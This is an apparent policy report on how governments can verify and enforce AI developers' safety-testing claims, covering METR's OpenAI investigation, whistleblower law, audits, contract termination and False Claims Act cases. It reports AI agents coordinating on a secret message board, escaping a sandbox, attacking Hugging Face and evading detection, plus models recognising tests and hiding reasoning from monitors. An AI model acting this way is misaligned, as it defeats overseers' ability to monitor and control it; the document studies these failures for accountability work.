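The lawyer would also find that OpenAI had set the period under investigation. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which left out the most important ones: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training. METR couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it. To analyse the transcripts, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often interpreted transcripts in the agents' favour.

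OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also said its team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced its judgment in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. In its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had made it slower to contest redactions.

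A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted a law forcing companies to let investigators in after serious incidents. The complaint about the terms is fair, but METR published findings that were clearly bad for OpenAI, which is some evidence that it didn't just write what OpenAI wanted.

Most outside evaluations go less deep. In 2025 METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on assurances about things it couldn't see, such as an assurance that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance. If such an assurance proved false, a government would at least have a specific statement to cite against the company.

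### Incident reports

An incident report can prove that a safeguard failed on a particular date, which is much harder to dispute than a forecast of risk. But someone at the company has to notice the failure first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's agents used a secret message board throughout May and June before they worked out how to reach the internet. Staff found the escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the agents broke out again undetected.

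When an incident has an outside victim, investigators have a second set of records. Hugging Face published its own timeline, and METR could compare it with the date OpenAI thought the attack had ended. If an agent escapes its sandbox but does nothing to anyone else, investigators have only the developer's logs. Even a statutory duty to report incidents does little to reveal failures that the company never detects.

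METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, a government that distrusts a company's account has to use its own powers to demand records, as California did when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

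### Insiders and the OpenAI firings

An outside evaluator could only suspect that a developer skipped a test, because a skipped test produces no result. The engineer who was supposed to run Veldane's escape test knows it was skipped, and so does whoever cancelled it. Their messages to each other might prove it in an afternoon.

In October 2026 OpenAI and three safety researchers it had fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, argued in public over how freely safety researchers may talk to outsiders. News of the firings broke on October 1, and the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information.

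*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak described being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in. Korbak answered that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

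OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan notes that it gave no more specific reason.

A company may have good grounds to dismiss people who share secrets, but OpenAI has said too little publicly for outsiders to check whether it had them. The dispute isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped or falsified a test. It matters for enforcement because it could deter other employees from reporting problems. The researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

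The rules for outside evaluators can also stop them from publishing what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements OpenAI signed on November 16 for METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to work inside the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the findings. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

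### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, they must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR.

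If the case reaches court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

The newer act would probably protect the engineer at Veldane. It wouldn't protect a salesperson who overheard the story, although an older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. The newer act therefore matters most when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law.

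At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay. An employment contract couldn't waive these rights. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

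Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill pays people for coming forward. Someone who reports a frontier developer may risk a very large salary and a stake in the company, and a lawsuit to recover them could take years. The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, but only when a falsehood has cost the government money. The Veldane engineer might qualify for a reward because an agency bought the model, but an engineer at a company with no government customers would not.

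### Why a good test result is weak evidence of safety

If the records turn up and show that Veldane ran the test and the model passed, they would be good evidence that Veldane didn't skip the test, but much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

If 20 of 100 models were dangerous, a test that caught 60% of dangerous models and never failed a safe one would stop 12. Of the 88 that passed, 8 would be dangerous, so passing would lower the risk that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 9%. A second test that caught 60% of the remaining dangerous models would bring that risk below 4%. But if those 8 passed because they recognised the test, a second test of the same kind might catch none of them. Nobody knows the true catch rate for a danger like escape.

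Tests also cover few situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face built up their plans by pooling discoveries during experiments in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Testing one agent in its sandbox could not have revealed this pooling.

The way a test is scored can greatly change its result. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time the task would take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts METR had flagged for problem behaviour counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. A developer could mislead a government without fabricating data by publishing only the figure it preferred.

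A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, close to the human baseline of 0.92. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately cheat on it, though recognising one doesn't mean it will cheat.

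Evaluators have often looked for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, and METR depended on that reasoning to reconstruct the July attack. That evidence is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace written reasoning yet.

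A government should be wary of a developer that offers a clean test result as proof of safety, because a careless developer can get one by luck. Harm that a model later causes does not necessarily mean its testing was lax, since even a careful developer can miss a danger. A government can more realistically prove whether the developer ran the tests it described, in the way it described them.

### Independent audits and who pays for them

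An auditor with access to a company's records could routinely check whether its safety testing was weak or hidden, without a leak or an attack. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes this approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' safety and security claims against non-public information and assess their practices against standards.

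They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, which is roughly the best of current practice. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, which nobody yet knows how to do. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's own statements. Even a basic audit should catch Veldane if the auditor asked for the log of the escape test.

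A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may choose a lenient one. Good experimental evidence from pollution control supports this concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own auditors. These auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

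AI regulators could copy most of that design by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors to them. Rechecking the audits would be harder than sending a second inspector to measure the same chimney, because few people can repeat a frontier evaluation, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

An auditor paid from a public fund would still depend on the developer unless the law also gave it a right to enter the developer's premises and see the records. METR charged OpenAI nothing and depended on it in much the same way, because OpenAI provided the transcripts, decided which questions METR could ask and controlled whether it was invited back.

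## Terminating an AI contract for cause, step by step

If an engineer at Veldane gives the agency proof that the escape test never took place, the contracting officer has to decide how to respond. An officer who terminates the contract for cause is accusing the company of a breach, and the government may have to prove it to a judge two or three years later.

### The rules for commercial purchases

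Agencies usually buy AI models as commercial products or services, so terminations usually follow Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and a standard clause, FAR 52.212-4. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, is rewriting both. It began posting interim replacements in 2025, and virtually all agencies have adopted them, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council formally proposed a new Part 12 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19, but gave no date for a final rule.

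Older guides cite FAR 12.403 for terminations, but the interim text on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site puts the termination procedure at 12.304 and uses 12.403 for very small purchases. The clause is still numbered 52.212-4, but the FAR Council says in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (2026) that it is considering new numbers beginning with 52.4 for every clause.

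An officer also has to read the signed contract, because agencies may tailor most paragraphs of the clause to customary commercial practice, including the one on termination for cause.

### From the complaint to the cure notice

The interim clause, as printed in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), allows the government to terminate a contract for cause if the contractor defaults, fails to comply with any contract term, or fails to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked.

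The officer must first match the complaint to a contract term. The clause makes a contractor's formal representations part of the contract, which helps if Veldane put its statement about testing in one. It also ranks the contract's documents in case they conflict, with the specification last, below any addenda. Software licences are usually in an addendum. If the testing promise appears only in the specification and Veldane's licence disclaims all promises about testing, the licence probably takes precedence. GSA's AI clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes, but the override protects only the duties in that clause.

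Failure to give adequate assurances may be the most useful ground for termination when the concern is safety testing. An officer with a credible report of a skipped test can ask Veldane to show that the model can't escape its sandbox, and an inadequate answer is itself a reason to terminate. Tribunals generally expect the officer to have reasonable grounds for concern before asking. Veldane can avoid termination on this ground by running the test now.

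The contracting officer next sends a cure notice, which describes the failure in writing and gives the contractor time to fix it. Under the old rules, the regulation required officers to send one, but the contract clause didn't mention it. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) pointed out this mismatch. The interim clause requires the notice for every failure except late delivery, so a contractor can now rely on its own contract.

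Neither the interim clause nor Part 12 sets the number of days a contractor has to cure a failure. FAR 52.249-8, the standard default clause for non-commercial fixed-price contracts, has traditionally given at least ten, and officers often use the same period for commercial purchases. Ten days, like the 15 in the sample testing term, is too short for a six-week test, so the officer should state in the notice whether the developer must only provide the log or must run the test, and allow more time for the test.

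Veldane might defend the wording of its statement or offer to run the test now. A test in September wouldn't make the January statement true, but it would give the agency much of what it paid for, and a tribunal may wonder why the officer refused the offer.

### The decision and the performance record

Under the old Part 12, officers were supposed to terminate only when doing so was in the government's best interests, and to consult a lawyer before terminating for cause. The interim text contains neither instruction, but consulting a lawyer first is still wise.

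The termination notice must give the reasons and tell the contractor which remedies the government will seek, or when it will decide. It must also state that this is the officer's final decision and that the contractor can appeal. The officer then reports the termination to the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System, a database that other officers check before awarding contracts. Under Part 12, past performance should be an important factor when agencies choose a supplier, so a company that wants more federal work may lose more from this entry than from the terminated contract.

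### What the contractor owes

After a termination for cause, the government owes nothing for products or services it hasn't accepted. The contractor is liable for any remedies the law provides. The largest is usually reprocurement costs, the extra amount the agency pays to buy a replacement. The old Part 12 named these costs as the preferred remedy, and the interim text drops that sentence, but the general right to recover them remains. To do so, an agency normally has to show that it bought something similar, paid a reasonable price and actually spent the money.

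Low introductory prices can make this remedy large. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access for $1. If an agency terminated such a deal for cause and had to buy a similar product at the market price, nearly the whole price of the replacement would be an excess cost.

The interim clause also limits what the agency can recover. The contractor isn't liable for consequential damages (losses that follow from a defect in something the government has accepted) unless it gave an express warranty. Without one, if an accepted model escaped its sandbox and damaged the agency's network, the agency would probably have to pay for the clean-up itself. An agency worried about escape should ask for an express warranty before it signs.

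### The appeal and the burden of proof

The Contract Disputes Act gives the contractor 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either side can then take the case to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

The leading case on who bears the burden of proof is the Federal Circuit's *Lisbon Contractors, Inc. v. United States* (1987). Lisbon was building a concrete flood channel and a bridge for the Soil Conservation Service, which had complained for months about Lisbon's superintendent, subcontractor and schedule. The two sides met on April 30, 1980, to resolve these problems, but lost their tempers over a technical change that Lisbon wanted. The agency's staff left the room for about twenty minutes, then returned and terminated the contract for default. Lisbon's president immediately withdrew the request for the change and offered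 to finish on time, even at a loss, but the contracting officer refused to discuss it.

The agency had never studied whether Lisbon could finish on time, and none of its witnesses addressed the question at trial. The Federal Circuit held that the government must prove the default, whichever forum the contractor chooses and whichever side is claiming money, so the government loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The court repeated an older description of default termination as "a drastic sanction" that requires good grounds and solid evidence.

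Because the government had not proved its case, the court treated the termination as one for convenience, as Lisbon's contract provided. The government lost its claim for about $477,000 in reprocurement costs and owed Lisbon money instead. The trial court had awarded Lisbon $95,748.15, but the appeal court ordered it to reduce that amount. The interim commercial clause also converts a failed termination for cause into one for convenience.

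Boards still apply *Lisbon* strictly. In June 2026 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled for Jaxon Construction, a roofing contractor that had missed deadlines and hadn't begun physical work when the Army sent its cure notice. According to the National Law Review, the Army had legitimate concerns but still had to prove that Jaxon couldn't reasonably finish in the time left. PilieroMazza's *Not So Fast* notes that the decision was made under an expedited procedure and sets no precedent.

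An agency with Veldane's contract would have an easier task in one respect, because it would have to prove that a statement about the past was false rather than predict whether the company will finish something on time. The engineers' messages might be enough to prove it.

The appeal may also produce evidence. In the 2023 *Eagle Peak* case, described in Inside Government Contracts' *It Makes No Deference* (2023), the Federal Circuit held that a termination doesn't depend on the officer's original reasoning, and that the government must prove the default afresh in court. This makes the government's job harder, but it also lets its lawyers use records they obtain from Veldane during the case. If the officer started with one engineer's account, the government could later rely on the manager's email that cancelled the test.

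### When the contract names no testing standard

Suppose the contract contains no statement about testing at all. The agency then has three possible arguments, and each needs different proof.

The agency could argue that the model isn't fit for its purpose. The commercial clause warrants that whatever the contractor delivers is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. To prove a breach, the agency would need a failure it can reproduce, on the version Veldane delivered, in the kind of work the contract describes. An agent that repeatedly breaks out of the agency's sandbox while processing invoices would be strong evidence. But that wouldn't prove that Veldane's testing was weak. If the model behaves well, the agency has no case under this warranty even if Veldane never tested it.

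The customer could argue that any competent developer would have run the test, so the contract implicitly required it. An expert would have to show a settled industry practice for models of this kind and explain how far Veldane fell short of it. METR's comparison of safety frameworks would help establish that developers commonly test for certain dangers. It would be less useful for establishing how many attempts a test should include or how strong the sandbox should be, since developers differ on those points. This argument is most likely to succeed when the developer ran no test at all.

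The agency could also ask the developer for adequate assurances and terminate if it doesn't get them. The agency then wouldn't have to prove what good testing is, but the contracting officer would still have to defend the demand as reasonable.

All three arguments depend on evidence that the purchasing rules make hard to get. Part 12 directs agencies to rely on the contractor's own testing to ensure commercial services meet the contract. It also generally bars agencies from requiring software suppliers to hand over technical information they don't customarily give the public. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can examine records directly related to many larger contracts for three years after final payment. That power might cover an existing test log, but the Comptroller General can't use it to make a company create one.

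### The A-12 and secret evidence

McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing the A-12 Avenger, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, for the Navy under a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion. The work was late and over budget when the Navy terminated the contract for default in January 1991. The Navy demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies sued to convert the termination to one for convenience and sought about $1.2 billion.

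One dispute was over the schedule. The Navy had extended the delivery dates because the prototypes were late, and in 2007 the Court of Federal Claims described that change as lying "at the heart of this dispute". Similarly, if an agency knows that a safety test is missing but keeps accepting the service and setting new deadlines, the contractor may argue that the agency has given up the right to terminate over the original deadline.

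The companies also argued that the government knew a great deal about stealth technology from other secret programmes and had failed to share it. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its disclosure would endanger national security, so the courts couldn't decide whether the defence was true. They still upheld the termination, most recently in the Federal Circuit's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. United States* (2009).

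The Supreme Court unanimously set that result aside in 2011, in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. It held that when secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defence to the government's claim of breach, the court should leave both sides where they stood on the day they filed suit. The courts therefore wouldn't help the Navy recover its $1.35 billion or the companies collect their $1.2 billion. The case went back to the lower courts, and the parties settled 23 years after the termination, in January 2014. The companies provided aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million in total.

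A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose an intelligence agency terminates Veldane's contract because the model failed a classified test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Veldane replies that the testers used the wrong settings, but needs the test items and transcripts to prove it. If the government withholds them as state secrets and Veldane's defence is plausible, a court might apply the 2011 ruling and refuse to help either side.

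The result would then depend on who was holding the money. An agency that had paid for two years in advance could not get any of it back through the courts, while one that paid monthly after receiving the service would keep whatever it had not yet paid. An agency that expects to rely on secret tests should pay in arrears. If an unclassified test can reveal the same weakness, the agency should run that too.

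The ruling shouldn't affect most disputes over confidential testing, because it concerns state secrets. Courts have other ways to handle a company's trade secrets, such as limiting who may read a document. Judges and lawyers with security clearances can also examine many classified records. GSA took a similar approach in its June draft, which Crowell reports would have required agencies to explain a finding of bias to the contractor "under appropriate confidentiality protections".

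### Lighter remedies

An agency can often end a contract without accusing the developer of default. Many federal contracts run for one year and give the government an option to extend them. Declining that option is the easiest choice to defend, because the agency can usually let the contract lapse without proving anything. This suits an officer who has serious doubts about a developer's testing but no evidence that would survive an appeal. However, other agencies won't learn about those doubts unless the officer records them in a performance evaluation.

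Suspending use is better when the danger may be urgent and the facts are unclear. GSA's clause now allows this at any time, so the agency can cut off an AI agent's network access the day it hears about the skipped test and investigate afterwards.

Withholding payment works best when the contractor can easily supply what is missing. Under the commercial clause, the contractor may offer only items that meet the contract, and the government pays for what it accepts. An agency whose contract requires a test file can therefore refuse to accept the model, and withhold payment, until the file arrives. An agency that does this over a file the contract didn't require is itself in breach.

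After acceptance, the agency can require the contractor to repair the product or perform the service again at no extra cost. If that won't solve the problem, it can seek a price reduction, which suits an agency that wants to keep the product despite the breach. The agency must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it, and before the item's condition changes substantially. The second condition could be a problem for AI buyers because developers often replace or update their models, so the defective version may no longer exist if the agency waits six months.

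The size of the reduction would also be hard to settle. Veldane would offer the cost of the test it skipped, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. The agency would argue that an untested model is worth much less than a tested one, but it would have no market price to support a specific figure.

An agency that mainly wants to end the contract can terminate for convenience. It pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the contractor's expected profit on the rest. The commercial clause requires the contractor to keep performing while any dispute is pending, which matters if the agency depends on the model.

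### The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. These were "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts.

Because the FAR doesn't cover these agreements, a wrongful termination for cause becomes a termination for convenience only if the parties included that term. The Contract Disputes Act generally doesn't apply either. Disputes usually go through steps set out in the agreement, often ending with a decision by a senior Pentagon official. After that, the company's route to court is less certain than under an ordinary contract.

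Under an ordinary contract, the conversion rule limits what the government owes after a wrongful termination. These agreements lack that rule, so the company could claim breach damages, possibly including lost profits. However, the agreements often let the government end them by giving notice and negotiating a final payment, so the Pentagon may rarely need to prove cause.

The Pentagon can also apply pressure more simply, through funding. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. If it loses confidence in a developer's testing, it can stop adding money. Because the parties negotiate the terms, it could also make a completed safety test one of the milestones that trigger payment. A developer that skipped the test wouldn't have earned the money, so the Pentagon could withhold it without having to argue that the developer breached the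 contract.

### AI contracts that governments have ended or recovered money from

In the best-known repayment involving AI, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired it to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

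This was in effect a price reduction. It worked because anyone could look up the references, so nobody had to prove what happened inside Deloitte. A skipped safety test, however, leaves no such evidence in the product.

Other governments have simply stopped using AI systems. The Los Angeles school district switched off its chatbot, Ed, in 2024 after the company that built it, AllHere, ran into financial trouble. The district had paid about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million. Chicago let its contract for the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter end the same year, after long-running criticism of the system's usefulness and effect on policing. None of these cases concerned safety testing, and no government appears to have terminated a frontier developer's contract for cause because its testing was inadequate.

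### Veldane's termination in dates and sums

Suppose a civilian agency's contract with Veldane begins on January 1, 2027, and includes GSA's AI clause and the statement about testing. The agency pays the $30 million in 24 monthly instalments of $1.25 million, each paid after that month's service.

On September 1 the engineer tells the contracting officer that the escape test never took place. Two days later the agency suspends the model's agents but keeps its chatbot running. On September 13 the officer sends a cure notice that quotes Veldane's statement and gives Veldane ten days to produce the test log.

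Veldane replies on September 23 with results from an earlier model and offers to run the test on the current one, which would take until early November. The officer asks for the full log of the earlier test and learns that the model had no tools it could have used to escape. On October 29 the officer terminates the contract for cause, effective October 31, and reports the termination to the federal database. The refusal to wait another week or so for the new test is probably the weakest point in the agency's case.

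By then Veldane has provided ten months of service, for which it receives $12.5 million. It loses the remaining $17.5 million. The agency buys 14 months of a rival's model at $1.5 million a month, or $21 million. That is $3.5 million more than it would have paid Veldane, and it claims the difference as reprocurement costs. Removing Veldane's model costs another $2 million, below the $7.5 million cap in GSA's clause. The agency demands $5.5 million in total.

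Veldane has until January 27, 2028, to appeal to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, or until late October 2028 to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It appeals to the board in January, and the board rules in November 2029. If the agency wins, Veldane owes the $5.5 million plus interest. If the agency loses, the board converts the termination to one for convenience. The agency then bears the $5.5 million and pays Veldane's reasonable termination costs, say $1.2 million for computing capacity it had reserved and couldn't resell.

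The agency would have borne the same costs if it had terminated for convenience, so terminating for cause adds mainly the expense of the appeal. If that comes to $1 million, the agency gains on average whenever its chance of winning is above about 15%, because a win leaves it $6.7 million better off. This doesn't justify terminating for cause on weak evidence, because a tribunal that found bad faith could also award Veldane its lost profits, and the agency would have damaged a company's reputation without good grounds.

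Veldane would lose $17.5 million in future payments, most of its total loss, even under a termination for convenience. A finding of cause adds $6.7 million and the entry in the federal database. Veldane may care more about the entry, so before the board rules it might offer the agency $4 million to change the termination to one for convenience. The agency would recover most of its money without the risk of losing before the board. But it would then have to correct the database entry, and the next agency to consider Veldane might never learn about the skipped test.

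## False safety statements to a government buyer: False Claims Act liability and debarment

Under the contract alone, Veldane owes the agency little more than the agency's losses from the termination. If Veldane knew its statement about testing was false, the government can also treat the company's invoices as fraudulent, claim three times the loss and bar the company from new federal work. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against dishonest suppliers, provides for the triple damages. The Justice Department obtained a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act in fiscal 2025, according to Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review*.

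### From a broken promise to a false claim

The government has to prove four things: a claim for payment, a falsehood, knowledge, and materiality, meaning that the falsehood would have mattered to the decision to pay. The statute, U.S. Code's *False claims*, covers a company that knowingly presents a false claim, causes someone else to present one, or uses a false statement material to one. The case is civil, so the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

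Veldane's claims are its monthly invoices, which probably don't mention testing. The government can still connect them to the skipped escape test. It can argue that Veldane won the contract by lying, which makes every later invoice a false claim. Or it can argue that each invoice was a half-truth, because Veldane billed for a tested model without disclosing that it had skipped the escape test.

Skipping the test isn't fraud in itself, because a developer that openly sold an untested model would have been lax but wouldn't have lied. The false statement also has to be one of fact. "Our model is safe" is mostly a judgement, while "we ran the escape test" is a factual claim that a single email could disprove. The line in Veldane's system card falls somewhere between the two.

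The Act can also reach a developer that sells through a reseller, even if GSA's flow-down terms do not. Swiss Automation, which machined parts for defence contractors, paid $421,234 to settle allegations that its poor protection of technical drawings had caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. It did not need to bill the Pentagon itself to face those allegations. If Veldane gave a reseller a false test statement to pass on to the agency, the government could similarly argue that Veldane had caused a false claim.

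### What the company believed

Veldane could again argue that its statement was vague enough to cover tests on an earlier model. Before 2023, some courts would have accepted any reasonable reading, regardless of what Veldane's managers believed.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of reporting high list prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices, while many customers paid less. A lower court excused the pharmacies because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains. It held that the knowledge requirement depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, and that deliberate ignorance or recklessness is enough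 to meet it.

So the manager's email cancelling the escape test could decide the case. If the manager wrote "the old results cover this", Veldane may have been careless without being fraudulent, but the loose wording won't protect the company if the manager wrote "nobody will check". A court might also call it reckless for a sales executive to sign the statement without asking the safety team anything.

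### What the agency would have done had it known

The leading case on materiality is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually known as *Escobar* after the family that brought it. Their teenage daughter died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific kinds of therapy. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service but fails to disclose a violation that makes the description misleading.

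But the Court also made materiality hard to prove. It gave the example of a health contract that requires American-made staplers. A clinic that uses foreign staplers has broken a term, and the government may even be entitled to withhold payment, but that doesn't make every bill fraudulent. A requirement is not automatically material just because the agency's contract calls it a condition of payment, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the ruling.

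The government's response to a known violation matters much more. If the government pays in full despite "actual knowledge" that a contractor broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was immaterial, according to a passage quoted in Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court’s Decision in Escobar*.

In the Veldane example, the agency heard from the engineer on September 1, kept the chatbot running, and paid $2.5 million for September and October. Veldane's lawyers would say that the agency knew and paid anyway, so it would have paid all along. The agency has decent answers. One engineer's report isn't actual knowledge, and the agency suspended the agents within two days and then sent a cure notice. It had also paid the first eight invoices, worth $10 million, without any warning. When *Escobar* went back to the lower court, the family's case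 survived partly because they had alleged that the payer did not know of the violations when it paid, according to Midpage's *United States ex rel. Escobar*.

An agency that accepts one reassuring line from every AI vendor has a weaker case than it may realise. *Escobar*'s strongest inference against materiality doesn't apply, because the agency doesn't know that a test is missing. But Veldane could show that the agency never asked for a log, and that it bought from two rivals whose system cards left out escape tests. A jury might conclude that the agency didn't care. Veldane's evidence would be stronger still if an official had noticed the gap and let it pass, which unfortunately gives officials a reason not to look.

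The agency can address this by treating testing as important before anything goes wrong. It can record why it wants the test, turn down a vendor that can't show one, and refuse payment when the test records don't arrive. If it can't stop using the model, it should at least dispute the payments in writing.

### Cybersecurity settlements as a precedent

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have brought a public False Claims Act case over an AI developer's safety testing. One could still be pending, because whistleblower suits begin under seal. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor (2025) expect misrepresented capabilities to become a problem as contracts grow. They put the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $4.6 billion in 2023, up from $356 million a year earlier.

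One dispute shows what an AI case might look like. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* reports that Rhombus Power, which claimed to have forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine almost to the day, often failed to deliver what it advertised to the military. A former vice president sued in 2026, alleging among other things that the company had mishandled classified information to make its products seem more capable. Rhombus says an outside law firm found nothing to corroborate these allegations. However, the dispute is about how well the product worked, not whether anyone had tested it for danger.

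Cybersecurity is a closer precedent because the government also relies there on what contractors report about their own work. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims over sales to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023, with no finding of liability. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that the machines' software had security weaknesses, that Illumina gave too few resources to the people responsible for product security, and that it falsely claimed to follow recognised standards. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina denied the accusations and said it settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty.

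The department complained of an inadequate process for finding security flaws and of false statements about that process. Its announcement did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine. The same complaint, with "dangerous capabilities" in place of "security flaws", would fit a developer that cut its testing team and still told agencies that it followed its framework.

Defence contractors have settled similar cases. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million, one of the larger cybersecurity settlements since the department began this campaign in 2022. The government alleged that from 2018 to 2024 the companies billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while knowing they hadn't met security requirements. They had allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside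 cloud company without proper safeguards and failed to write required security plans. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in 2024, said it had fixed the problems within months and settled without admitting liability.

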